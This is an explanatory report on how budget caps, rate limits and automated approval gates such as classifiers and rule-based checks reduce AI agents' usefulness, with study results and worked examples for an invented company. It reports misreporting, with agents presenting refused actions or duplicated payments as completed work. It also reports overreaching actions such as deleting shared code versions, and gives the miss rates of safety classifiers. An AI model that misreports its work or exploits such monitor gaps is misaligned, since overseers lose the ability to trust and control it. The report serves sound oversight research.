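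Training can make agents better at keeping to a budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two small Qwen3.5 models on simulated phone-app tasks and stated the remaining budget at every turn. Before this training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller one 19%. The researchers compared ways of rewarding the models for staying within budget, and the better ones raised both the share of tasks completed within budget and the share of runs that ended within budget without being cut off.

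These two measures can conflict. One training method rewarded the model only for success within the budget, and another added a fixed penalty for any overspending. Models trained with the penalty generally kept to their budgets best, but they completed fewer tasks within budget. On average they were 6 points behind the best method for each budget, compared with 3.3 points for models trained without the penalty. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have made the models hesitant near the limit. An operator that looks only at how often its agent overspends could therefore mistake an agent that gives up too early for one that manages its budget well.

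The trained models also fitted more tool calls into each step when the budget was tight. With a budget of 10 steps, agents from three of the training methods made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. A model trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget, so counting how many of that model's runs finished within 10 steps would not have shown how many tasks a budget-trained agent can complete in 10 steps. The batching also matters for safety, because 10 steps then allow about 19 actions, so a budget meant to limit damage should count tool calls instead of steps.

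### Estimating what stopped runs would have needed

Once a cap is in force, a company can no longer tell from its log how much the expensive tasks need. Every success that the invented company records under its $2 cap used $2 or less, so the cap will seem generous even for the most expensive success. In statistical terms, the runs that the cap stopped are censored, because the company knows only that they needed more than $2.

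Leaving out the stopped runs makes tasks look cheaper than they are, while assuming that $2 more would have completed all of them overstates the benefit of a higher cap. A better approach is to continue a random sample of them in a copy of the company's systems. Suppose the company continues 15 of the 30 stopped runs until they succeed or reach $4, and four succeed. Because half the stopped runs were sampled, each success counts double, so an estimated eight of the 30 would have succeeded with a $4 cap, raising total successes from 128 to 136. With so few runs, the true number of extra successes could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 14, but the company can add to the sample every week. The sample must be random because choosing runs that look nearly finished would make the estimate too high.

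*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses this weighting to predict an upper bound on the number of steps each new task will need. The operator chooses how often the bound should hold, such as for 90% of tasks. Because observing every task up to its bound would cost too much, the method does so only for some, selecting each with a known probability p. An observed task that needs more steps than its bound counts as 1/p misses. With a 90% target, the bounds for later tasks rise when the weighted misses exceed 10% and fall when they are below it.

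Weighting alone gave higher bounds than necessary, so Lotan and colleagues also estimate how likely a miss was on each task they did not observe. A correction prevents poor estimates from biasing the result on average. They tested this method on records of software repairs, searches for medical documents and instruction-following exercises. In the repair and search tests, the uncorrected predictions were too low and held for fewer than 90% of tasks. The bounds from weighting alone held for more than 90%, while the full method produced lower bounds that held for close to 90%.

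The 90% is an average over all tasks, so the bounds could hold for nearly every simple request and fail for most difficult ones. An operator should therefore check them separately for each kind of task it cares about. The method also treats a task that the agent can never complete as one that needs infinitely many steps. The invented company's agent fails 30% of its tasks however much it spends, so no cap is high enough for 90% of them, and the company has to choose a target below 70%. For a target of 65% of all tasks, the lowest sufficient cap in its table is $4.

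### Caps on longer tasks

Success levelled off at 10 steps, 30 calls or under a million tokens for the tasks and models in those tests, but this may not hold for work that takes an agent hundreds of calls. Suppose 90% of a company's tasks take fewer than 30 calls and the rest take between 200 and 400. A live test with caps of 10 to 50 calls would show success levelling off at 30 and would miss the second rise after 200. The longer tasks might be the ones the company most wants done.

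Some of the tests show signs of such gains. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated runs that had already used 5 million weighted tokens, this time without a cut-off, and some improved greatly with more tokens. On a harder set of app tasks, Lamb and colleagues' larger model continued to complete more tasks as its budget rose beyond 29 steps, the highest used in its training. But Model E made little progress on Seah and colleagues' puzzles, however many tokens it had.

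Extra budget helps only if the agent is still making progress when the budget runs out. In the defensive security work in *Beyond Success Rate*, additional money often paid for more log searches after the agent had already missed the crucial clue. Reviewing a sample of stopped runs can help an operator judge whether to raise the cap. If the agent was still working through a sensible plan, a higher cap is worth testing, but if it was repeating itself, a better model or better instructions will probably help more.

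Token use also grows faster than the number of steps, because the model usually rereads the whole history at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, the total that the model reads over n steps is proportional to n(n + 1)/2. Doubling the number of steps from 15 to 30 therefore raises the total from 120 units to 465, almost four times as much. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark in which agents judge scientific ideas, raising the limit from 15 messages to 30 and then 50 often increased token use more than proportionally. Caching makes rereading cheaper, but an operator still can't convert a step budget into a token budget at a fixed rate.

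A single cap for all tasks therefore affects long tasks most. An operator with a mixed workload should draw a separate curve for each kind of task. It should also run at least a sample of the longest tasks without a cap, on a copy of its systems, to see how large a budget the successful runs need. The invented company might find that $1 is enough for updating customer records, while orders that involve several suppliers need $6. Separate caps could save more money than a general cap of $4 and stop fewer of the orders.

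## Measuring the cost of a rate limit

A rate limit mainly reduces an agent's usefulness by delaying it, since the agent can usually continue after a short wait, whereas an agent that reaches its budget has to stop. A rate-limited agent fails a task only if something else goes wrong during the wait, such as a deadline passing, a connection timing out or the agent giving up. An operator should measure delays and failed tasks separately, because a limit that adds only seconds to most tasks can still make a few fail.

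### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. A "token" here is a permission to take one action, not a unit of text that a model reads. The bucket gains r permissions per minute, up to a maximum of b. Each action uses one permission, and if the bucket is empty, the next action waits until a new permission arrives.

Suppose the invented company gives its agent a bucket of 20 permissions, refilled at ten a minute, and the agent has to send 80 order confirmations at once. The first 20 go out immediately. The other 60 follow at ten a minute, so the last one leaves about six minutes late. If the agent instead spreads the 80 confirmations evenly over ten minutes, it needs only eight permissions a minute and the limit delays none of the confirmations. The daily total of actions is the same in both cases, so the operator needs to know when each action happened.

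Many agents take one action after another at a fairly steady pace. If an agent starts with a full bucket and takes n actions at a pace of a per minute, it finishes late by roughly

delay = (n − b) / r − n / a,

or not at all if this is negative. At 20 messages a minute, the 80 confirmations would take four minutes without the limit and six with it, a delay of two minutes.

Bucket size and refill rate affect safety differently. In T minutes without a review, the agent can take up to b + r × T actions, which is 1,220 in two hours with these settings. To cut the six-minute delay to five, the company could enlarge the bucket to 30 permissions or refill it at 12 a minute. Over those two hours, the larger bucket allows ten more actions and the faster refill allows 240 more. The larger bucket is the safer choice unless someone would notice a problem within five minutes.

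### Delay and missed deadlines

The operator measures delay by logging when the agent requested each action and when the action ran, then calculating the share of actions delayed and the time added to each task. Adding up the waits of individual actions overstates the delay to the task, because many actions can wait at once. In the burst of 80 confirmations, the 60 delayed messages wait a total of 183 minutes, but the task finishes only six minutes late.

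The average added time can also mislead, because it leaves out tasks that fail because of the limit. Suppose the limit delays 40 of the invented company's 200 weekly tasks. Of these, 36 finish an average of three minutes late, two miss a supplier's cut-off time, and two fail because the agent gives up when the limit refuses an action. The delay averages only about half a minute over all 200 tasks, but the company has lost four successes. If a finished task is worth $10 and an hour of delay costs $5, the lost tasks cost $40 and the delays cost $9. The two orders that missed the cut-off count only as lost tasks, not as delays.

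The company can estimate these figures before it installs the limit by replaying a log of the agent's past actions. A short program goes through the actions in order, uses one permission for each and works out when the action would have run under the limit. If an action is delayed, the program also delays the actions that depend on it. The company then compares each task's added time with its slack, the time left before its deadline. Other limits can reduce the slack. Under a 35-minute cap like the one in *Bounded Autonomy*, a task that normally takes 32 minutes has only three minutes of slack, so a six-minute delay would put it over the cap.

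A single score can also combine success and delay. *AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026), a benchmark of agents under resource limits, reduces the credit for a success in proportion to how far it overran the time allowed, and does the same for cost and memory. A task that takes ten minutes when five were allowed counts as half a success. This suits work that loses value gradually, but it would give partial credit to an order that reached the supplier after closing time.

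### Refusals and retries

Some rate limits hold an action until a permission is available, while others refuse it and leave the agent to try again. A refusal can turn a short delay into a lost task. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models in 24 scenarios involving a rate limit. When the error message included "Wait before retrying.", the agents recovered in only 6% of trials. They averaged 0.37 tool calls per trial, so in most trials they made none. When the message specified a wait of a few seconds and the tool to call again, recovery rose to 88%. A test of a rate limit should therefore use the exact message the agent will see in production.

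The software around the agent can also retry on its behalf. In *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), it retries up to eight times after a rate-limit error, with increasing pauses. If the pauses started at one second and doubled each time, they would total 255 seconds, so an action that had to wait six minutes for permission would still fail.

Retrying after a rate-limit refusal is fairly safe, because the action has not run. After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the action ran. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this problem in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email. After explicit errors, including rate-limit refusals, agents duplicated an action in only 0.4% of runs. When software automatically retried after timeouts and server errors as well as rate-limit refusals, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell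 from 72% to 50%. Software that retried only after rate-limit refusals and temporary outages made almost no difference.

A rate limit that holds actions can cause timeouts. Suppose a payment is held for three minutes until a permission is available, but the agent's software stops waiting for an answer after one. The agent checks the account, sees no payment and sends another, and eventually both go through. Li tested requests that timed out and then took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them, though not a rate limit of this kind. Six leading models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, despite instructions to do everything exactly once. In 90% of all the main runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The operator therefore has to check the final records for duplicates.

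One remedy is to wait longer before checking whether the action has run. With the 90-second delay, the action ran exactly once in 43% of runs when the agent waited 60 seconds, and in 99% when it waited 120 seconds, which added about a minute to the average run. This works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. An operator can guarantee a maximum delay for its own rate limit by capping the queue. With at most 60 actions waiting and ten permissions a minute, no action waits more than six minutes.

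Another remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. When Li made every service accept such keys, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault. The share of runs with duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9%.

Agents can also avoid duplicates by leaving work unfinished. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested models on single decisions about what to do after a timeout in four simulated software tasks. In one experiment, the agent could safely retry with its original key, but some prompts also showed a second key that would not work. GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", but in only 22 of 40 when it called the key unrelated. Luna created no duplicates with either wording, but left one task unresolved with the first and 18 with the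 second. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, retried safely every time. The experiment did not involve rate limits, but it shows why an operator should count unfinished tasks as well as duplicates.

### Agents that share a limit

When several agents share one bucket, a burst from one can delay the others. Suppose one agent requests 80 actions at once and a second agent requests a single action a minute later. If the bucket holds 20 permissions and gains ten a minute, 50 of the first agent's actions are still waiting when the second agent makes its request. If the limit serves requests in order of arrival, the second agent waits just over five minutes. If the limit alternates between the two agents, the second agent waits at most 12 seconds, and the first agent's burst finishes about six seconds later than it would under order of arrival. The agents take the same total number of actions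 per minute either way, so alternating gives the operator the same protection with much less delay for the second agent.

To measure this interference, an operator can run or replay each agent alone under the limit, then all of them together. The interference is the extra delay when they run together. It is best to report it for each agent, because a five-minute wait for one urgent action hardly changes an average over 81 actions.

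Giving each agent its own bucket would remove the interference but weaken the protection. If each of the fifty purchasing agents that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler imagine could place ten orders a minute, together they could place 500.

### Safety limits and provider limits

Agents also run into rate limits unrelated to safety, which providers of AI models and other online services set to protect their capacity or to charge more for higher limits. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns that software ignoring model providers' limits is prone to slowdowns and incomplete outputs. Delays from providers' limits would occur without the safety limit, so the baseline has to include them. If a supplier's website accepts only eight orders a minute, a safety limit of ten a minute on the same orders adds no delay. The operator's log should record which limit caused each delay or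 refusal.

A provider's limit can also distort a comparison between agents. In Li's tests, GPT-4.1 had a separate, low quota and completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li excluded it from the pooled results.

The evidence on how many tasks agents fail because of provider limits is weak. In the text of *AgentSLABench*, Madiraju and Madiraju attribute 45% of a travel-planning agent's failures to rate limits on flight searches, but their table of failures has no rate-limit category and attributes only 15% to timeouts. They ran the agent with three random seeds, and its 83% success rate has a 95% interval from 0% to 100%. They also did not compare runs with and without the rate limit, so even a reliable 45% would not show how many more trips the agent could have planned without it. They suggest that future versions include token buckets, which would make that comparison possible.

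We have found no controlled test of a safety rate limit on AI agents. Such a test would have to include the bursts of activity and the deadlines of real work.

### Throttling computer viruses

Security researchers faced a similar problem two decades ago when trying to slow computer viruses without slowing ordinary users. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected computer tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to the same machines. Williamson therefore proposed limiting only the rate of connections to new machines, and tested this limit on records of web browsing.

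*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working rate limit. A computer can connect freely to the five machines it contacted most recently. Connections to other machines may have to wait in a queue, which releases one destination per second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections. It stopped Nimda, a real virus, in a quarter of a second, after one connection got through. A throttle that serves several computers keeps a separate queue for each, so a virus on one does not delay the others.

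Twycross and Williamson measured the effect on normal work by recording traffic on Hewlett-Packard's internal network and replaying it through a simulated throttle. In preliminary results, most of the traffic passed without delay, and the throttle did not mistake any legitimate traffic for a virus. Researchers who installed it on their own machines reported no slowdown. Twycross and Williamson considered avoiding slowdowns as important as stopping viruses, since users would soon uninstall a throttle that made their email too slow. But they do not report how long the delayed connections waited, so the results don't show whether a few users had long delays.

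Williamson later designed a similar throttle for email, because viruses send messages faster than people do and to many different addresses. An operator could use the same idea to reduce the delay that a rate limit causes an agent. Suppose 74 of the invented company's 80 order confirmations go to existing customers and six go to new addresses. A bucket of 20 permissions that applies only to new addresses would delay none of the 80, while the general limit delays 60.

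However, the protection may be much weaker for agents than for viruses. A virus has to contact many machines to spread, but an agent can do serious harm with actions that look like its normal work. If the hijacked email assistant in OWASP's example forwards everything to one address, a throttle like Williamson's would treat that address as familiar after the first message and let the rest through at full speed. The company could add a limit on messages to each recipient, but it would have to measure how much the two limits together delay legitimate work, such as a long exchange with one customer.

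## Measuring the cost of automated approval checks

An approval gate should stop only harmful actions, whereas a rate limit slows harmless ones just as much. How much a gate reduces an agent's usefulness therefore depends on how often it refuses harmless actions and on what the agent does next. Software can check thousands of actions a week without tiring human reviewers, but over that many checks even a low error rate can affect many tasks.

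### Rules and classifiers

Some automated gates check each proposed tool call against fixed rules. One rule might block any refund above $100, and another might block the cancellation of a plane ticket unless the database shows that the fare allows it. Other gates use a classifier, an AI model that reads the proposed action, usually with part of the conversation, and decides whether to allow it. A classifier can handle questions that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as whether "tidy up my files" gives the agent permission to delete them. However, it is slower than a rule, costs money to run and may give different answers to the same question.

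Operators can combine deny rules with a classifier. In Claude Code, a user's "deny" rules block an action whether or not the classifier is on, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, use these rules to forbid the most dangerous commands and leave other decisions to the classifier. An operator can isolate the classifier's effect by keeping the deny rules in the baseline.

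Both kinds of gate have a false-block rate, the share of harmless actions they refuse, and a miss rate, the share of harmful actions they let through. When harmful actions are rare, most refusals can be wrong even if the false-block rate is low. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the gate refuses 0.4% of the harmless actions and eight of the harmful ones. The gate then makes about 40 false blocks, so five out of six refusals are wrong.

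### How false blocks accumulate

If a gate refuses each harmless action with probability f, the chance of at least one false block in a task with n checked actions is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a task with 40 checked actions has about a 15% chance of at least one false block. A stopping gate could lose every task that has a false block. A retry gate would lose only about 1.5% of tasks if the agent recovers nine times in ten. The invented company's agent has 140 acceptable successes a week without a gate. If every task involved 40 checked actions, a stopping gate would lose 21 of these successes and a retry gate would lose two.

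The formula assumes that false blocks occur at random. In practice, a gate may wrongly block one kind of action, such as emailing an invoice, every time, so the false blocks affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts. An operator should therefore count the tasks that contain a false block as well as measuring the rate per action.

Counting all refusals is easier but less informative. At the software company Gusto, roughly 10% of one team's session transcripts included a refusal by Anthropic's classifier. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not slow legitimate work, but the figure includes both correct refusals and false blocks. It does show that at most about 10% of that team's sessions had a false block.

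### Anthropic's evaluation of its classifier

Gusto's engineers were using auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves Claude Code's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an evaluation from March 2026. Fixed rules first allow read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier.

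The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the operator pays for the longer reasoning only occasionally. Anthropic measured the errors of the first stage alone and of both stages together:

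| | Harmless actions refused, from 10,000 real actions | Missed, of 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action goes beyond what the user would have approved. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent tried to delete the versions on a shared server.

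The second stage avoids about 8.1 false blocks per 100 harmless actions, but lets through about ten more of every 100 overreaching ones. With the first stage alone, a task with 40 checked actions would have a 97% chance of at least one false block, assuming the errors are independent. Even an agent that recovers well would waste a lot of time on retries.

The false-block rate is precise for the work of Anthropic's employees, who supplied the 10,000 actions, but it may differ at other companies. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 include actions that the fixed rules let through. If they do, the rate among actions that reach the classifier is higher than 0.4%.

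The miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and compare designs, so the classifier may miss a larger share of new ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step back from careful manual review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made the classifier the default for many subscribers in August 2026, after tests in which it caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

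### After a refusal

Auto mode starts as a retry gate. When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode becomes a stopping gate. The system stops the agent and asks the user to decide, or ends the run if it is unattended.

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need 5,000 checked actions on average to accumulate 20 false blocks. Three in a row is more likely, because an agent often responds to a refusal by trying something similar. If each new attempt after a false block had a 10% chance of another refusal, fewer than 0.2% of tasks with 40 checked actions would reach three in a row. At a 50% chance, about 4% would. An operator that leaves agents running overnight needs to know how often an attempt that follows a false block is also refused.

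Anthropic says that a false block leads to one retry, after which the agent usually finds another way, but it does not publish a recovery rate. An operator can estimate this rate by measuring what share of tasks with a false block still end in an acceptable success. Running the same tasks without the gate shows how many would have failed anyway.

The agent may also fail to mention a refusal. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents simulated projects with steps to complete in a set order. A gate refused to record steps that were out of order, cancelled or already done, and told the agent about the refusal on its next turn. With a small model, Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused actions looked like completed work in the agent's reply to the user. When the gate reported each refusal in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases, and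 the success rate did not change.

### Why success rose on airline tasks

In July, September and October 2026, researchers tested rule-based gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. An AI model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy. The grader checks the final state of the database. In the airline part, the tools carry out almost any correctly formatted request, so the agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it.

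In the July test, Reddy and colleagues wrote four rules by hand. The rules block ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage updates, changes to the number of passengers and changes to records the agent has not read. Each blocked action returns a reason. If a rule crashes, the action goes ahead. This keeps software faults from blocking valid actions, but it also lets through actions the rule would have blocked.

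Zhang and colleagues tested a gate built from the written airline policy in September. In October, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model with 26 billion parameters convert the policy documents into candidate rules. Ordinary software then repaired or discarded rules that could not work and merged duplicates, leaving ten rules for the airline and five for an online shop. Some of these rules require a condition, such as the customer's confirmation, and refuse the action if there is no record of it. The average success rates per trial were:

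| Test | Without the gate | With the gate | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | +4.0 to +21.2 |
| July, airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% | +0.4 to +20.8 |
| September, airline, Qwen3-235B | 39% | 54% | +4 to +26 |
| October, airline, Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% | −1.2 to +18.0 |
| July, retail | 62.5% | 57.8% | Includes zero |
| October, retail, Gemma 4 26B | 52.4% | 50.2% | −7.9 to +3.5 |

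On the airline tasks, a violation usually makes the task fail because it leaves the database in the wrong state. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel a non-refundable ticket. Without the gate, the agent cancels it and fails the task. If the gate blocks the cancellation, the ticket stays valid and the agent has another chance to explain the policy.

The detailed results support this explanation. In Reddy and colleagues' test of GPT-4o mini, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something. The change on the other 24 was small enough that it could be due to chance. A second test with 15 new trials per task produced almost the same overall gain. In one task, where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation, agents passed all 16 trials with the gate and at most one of 16 without it.

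The agent also became more consistent with the gate. GPT-4o mini succeeded in all five trials on 8% of tasks without the gate and 26% with it. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, this share rose from 20% to 32%. Their agent made 353 database changes without the gate, about two thirds of which violated the policy. With the gate, it made 116 changes but completed more tasks.

A gate can't produce such gains if the agent rarely breaks rules. Zhang and colleagues also tried the airline gate on Qwen3.6-35B. Only 3.5% of that agent's runs contained errors the gate could catch, and the gate did not change the agent's success rate.

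Some of the gain may come from the information the gate provides rather than from its refusals. When Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B the relevant record but left the model free to ignore it, success was 52%, close to the 54% with the gate and well above the 39% with neither. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons attached to their refusals may have helped the agent. An operator should test whether displaying the same information raises success as much. Displaying it would not replace the gate as a protection, since the agent could still take a forbidden action.

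### Why retail results pointed the other way

In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already enforce many of the shop's rules. For instance, if the agent tries to cancel a shipped order, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. The gate therefore has fewer hidden failures to prevent, but its mistakes can still make a task fail.

Reddy and colleagues attribute most of their 4.7-point drop to a faulty rule that kept blocking the agent's corrected requests even though the tool would have accepted them. They used only eight tasks, so chance may also have contributed. Yu and colleagues used 114 tasks and found a smaller drop of 2.2 points, which may be due to chance. They point out that an agent that changes an order's items first can no longer correct the address, because the shop allows only one modification per order. This happens with and without the gate, so it doesn't explain the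 drop.

The gate's cost also disappears when only acceptable successes, those without a violation, are counted. Violations occurred in 52 of the agent's 239 successful retail runs without the gate and in 11 of 229 with it. Acceptable successes therefore rose from 41.0% to 47.8% of all runs, an increase of 6.8 points (interval 2.0 to 11.8).

The size of this gain depends on whether the policy lets one "yes" cover several changes. Yu and colleagues' rules require a new confirmation for each change, and most of the 52 violations were second changes that the agent made after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one "yes" may cover several changes announced together, acceptable success without the gate was already 47.1%, and the gain shrinks to 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Acceptable successes did not fall under either reading.

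### Checking each rule for false blocks

A higher overall success rate can hide a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues compared each refused action with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a false block whenever the solution included that action:

| What the rule refuses | Refusals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible cancellations | 161 | 0 |
| Changes to records the agent has not read | 90 | 20 |
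| Incorrect baggage updates | 42 | 40 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage rule was wrong 95% of the time, but the set of rules that included it raised success by 12 points. Removing it from a larger set of five rules raised success by three points. The researchers credit the cancellation rule with most of the overall gain, but removing that rule lowered success by only two points. They give no confidence intervals for these differences, so the evidence on how much each rule contributes is weak.

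The method can also undercount false blocks. If the agent tries to make a harmless change that is not in the reference solution, the method counts a refusal as correct. A reviewer could find such cases by checking a sample of refusals against the policy.

The reviewer should not rely on a second set of rules that may contain the same mistake. One of Yu and colleagues' rules, meant to stop changes to basic-economy flights, also refused cabin upgrades on those flights, which the policy allows. The researchers' separate set of 16 hand-written airline rules contained the same mistake, so it agreed with all 228 refusals in their comparison. They found the mistake by giving a more capable AI model the full policy and the conversations, then checking its objections against the records.

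That model disagreed with 57 of the 109 refusals it reviewed, but 48 of those disagreements depended on whether one "yes" can cover several changes. An operator has to settle such questions of interpretation before it can count false blocks.

Automatically generated rules can block actions that agents need to take. The policy of a simulated phone company required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. Yu and colleagues' system turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs, but the researchers found the error by replaying recorded runs before they put the rule into use. An early version of another rule blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the tools needed to identify the customer, so the agent would have failed every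 task.

Fixed rules also work poorly when the right decision depends on interpreting a conversation. PM-Bench tests whether an agent notices when it is time to do something it was asked to do earlier. Zhang and colleagues tried a gate that refused any action that a model judged was not yet due. With the gate, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate fell from 63% to 55%. The gate refused about 22 actions per run, and 17 of those actions were correct.

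Using a model as the checker can also slow the agent considerably. On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues replaced their rules with a model that read the conversation before every database change. Success per trial was almost the same, at 47.2% compared with 47.6% with the rules, but the average run took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. The rules took a few millionths of a second per decision. The model made 347 checks over 250 runs. When the checker was a model running on the researchers' own hardware, the agent succeeded in all five trials on 16% of tasks, half as many as with the rules.

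### Refusing a task before it starts

A gate can also check a whole task before the agent begins. In *CURA* (August 2026), Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues tested an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks, 27 of them impossible. Before each task, a model inspected files and open windows, searched the web where necessary and decided whether the task was feasible. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the 334 possible ones.

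Refusing an impossible task is the correct result on this benchmark, so the gate can raise the success rate as well as save up to 100 wasted steps. The agent probably would not have recognised many of these tasks as impossible, since it never used its option to declare failure in about 9,100 model calls. It is encouraging that the gate made no false refusals, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, or almost two tasks a week for the invented company.

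Kumar and colleagues' results also show how much stopping tasks halfway can reduce the number solved. They built a monitor that detects signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and unusually long runs, and set one version to raise an alarm in 10% of successful runs. If every alarm had ended the run, the share of tasks fully solved would have fallen from 80.3% to 72.3%, and the agent would have used 28% fewer output tokens.

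In another experiment, an alarm instead brought in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to correct the agent or make a new plan. This version raised alarms more readily. When the researchers repeated the flagged runs, eight of the 46 that had originally succeeded ended in failure, but 23 that had originally failed were successful. The share of tasks fully solved rose to 84.5%. The increase doesn't measure the effect of the alarm alone, because some of it probably comes from the second attempt and the stronger model.

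### When to expect a gain or a loss

A gate is most likely to raise an agent's success rate when the agent often attempts actions that would ruin its task, the tools would carry them out, and the available records show that they are wrong. The agent must also be able to continue after a refusal. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept attempting a forbidden action, the gate refused it each time, and all five trials failed. A gate is more likely to lower the success rate when violations are rare, the tools already prevent them, or the gate often refuses harmless actions.

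As a rough calculation,

change in acceptable successes ≈ V × c × r − F × (1 − s),

where V is the number of tasks in which the agent would break a rule without the gate, c is the share of those that the gate catches, and r is the share of caught tasks that then end in an acceptable success. F is the number of otherwise acceptable tasks with a false block, and s is the share of these from which the agent recovers.

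Suppose the invented company's agent would break a rule in ten tasks a week. A retry gate catches 83% of them, and the agent then completes half of those acceptably, which adds about four successes. The gate also wrongly blocks another 21 tasks, and the agent recovers in 90% of them, so about two are lost. The net gain is about two acceptable successes a week. With a stopping gate, the agent could not recover from any refusal, and the company would lose all 21 wrongly blocked tasks. If a later model broke a rule in only one task a week, the retry gate would add less than half a success and still lose about two.

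## Estimating a new gate's cost from existing logs

Operators can often estimate the effect of a stricter gate before installing it by using logs of what the agent did without it. A live trial would show the effect directly, but it exposes customers to whatever goes wrong. Separate testing costs money and may not resemble the agent's real work. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much operators can learn about a new gate from existing logs and compares the resulting estimates with live runs.

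### Replaying a run up to the first difference

The gates they studied act on a risk score. A second AI model, the monitor, scores each action the agent proposes, and the gate refuses any action that scores above a threshold. To replay a logged run, the operator goes through the recorded scores in order until it reaches the first action that the new gate would treat differently from the old one. Up to that action, the run would have gone the same way with either gate. The evidence the operator needs for the rest depends on what the new gate does next:

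| Effect of the new gate on the run | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|
| It refuses nothing that the old gate allowed | The outcome in the log |
| It refuses an action and ends the run | A value that the operator declares for a stopped run |
| It refuses an action and the agent continues | New runs from a saved state |

Suppose the invented company has a week's log of its agent working without a gate, with 140 acceptable successes in 200 tasks. The new gate would have refused nothing in 150 of the tasks, 112 of which were successes. It would have refused at least one action in the other 50, 28 of which were successes.

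If the new gate is a stopping gate, all 50 of those runs count as failures, and acceptable successes fall from 140 to 112. If it is a retry gate, the log gives only a range, from 112 to 162, because the agent might fail all 50 tasks after the refusal or, if it broke no rule beforehand, complete them all acceptably. To narrow the range, the company restores a copy of its systems to the moment of each refusal and lets the agent carry on from there. If 24 of the 50 reruns end in an acceptable success, the estimate is 136, a loss of four a week.

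### A run of four actions

Zhao and colleagues use a made-up run to illustrate the gaps in a log. An agent without a gate takes four actions, which the monitor scores at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 would block the third.

With a stopping gate, the operator has to decide how to score a stopped run, because no run in the log stopped this way. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task, include any harm and spending from before the stop, and assume that no harm follows. That assumption can be wrong, because a half-finished task can itself do damage.

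In one of the logs, a stopping gate would have ended 37.2% of runs before any harm occurred. If stopped runs are assumed to cause no later harm, replay predicts harm in 3.9% of all runs, close to the 3.0% in live tests that used the same assumption. If 16% of the stopped runs later led to harm, the predicted figure would rise to almost 10%.

The log must also record when harm happened. Suppose it shows only that the agent broke a rule at some point in the four-action run. The gate would have prevented the harm if the fourth action broke the rule, but would have acted too late if the second did. The operator couldn't learn which case is typical from thousands more runs recorded in the same way. Using the timing of harm in a log of 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues could establish with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would leave harm in at most 6.4% of runs. Without the timing, the lowest limit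 they could establish was 15.9%. The number of lost successes doesn't depend on this timing, since a stopped run counts as a failure either way.

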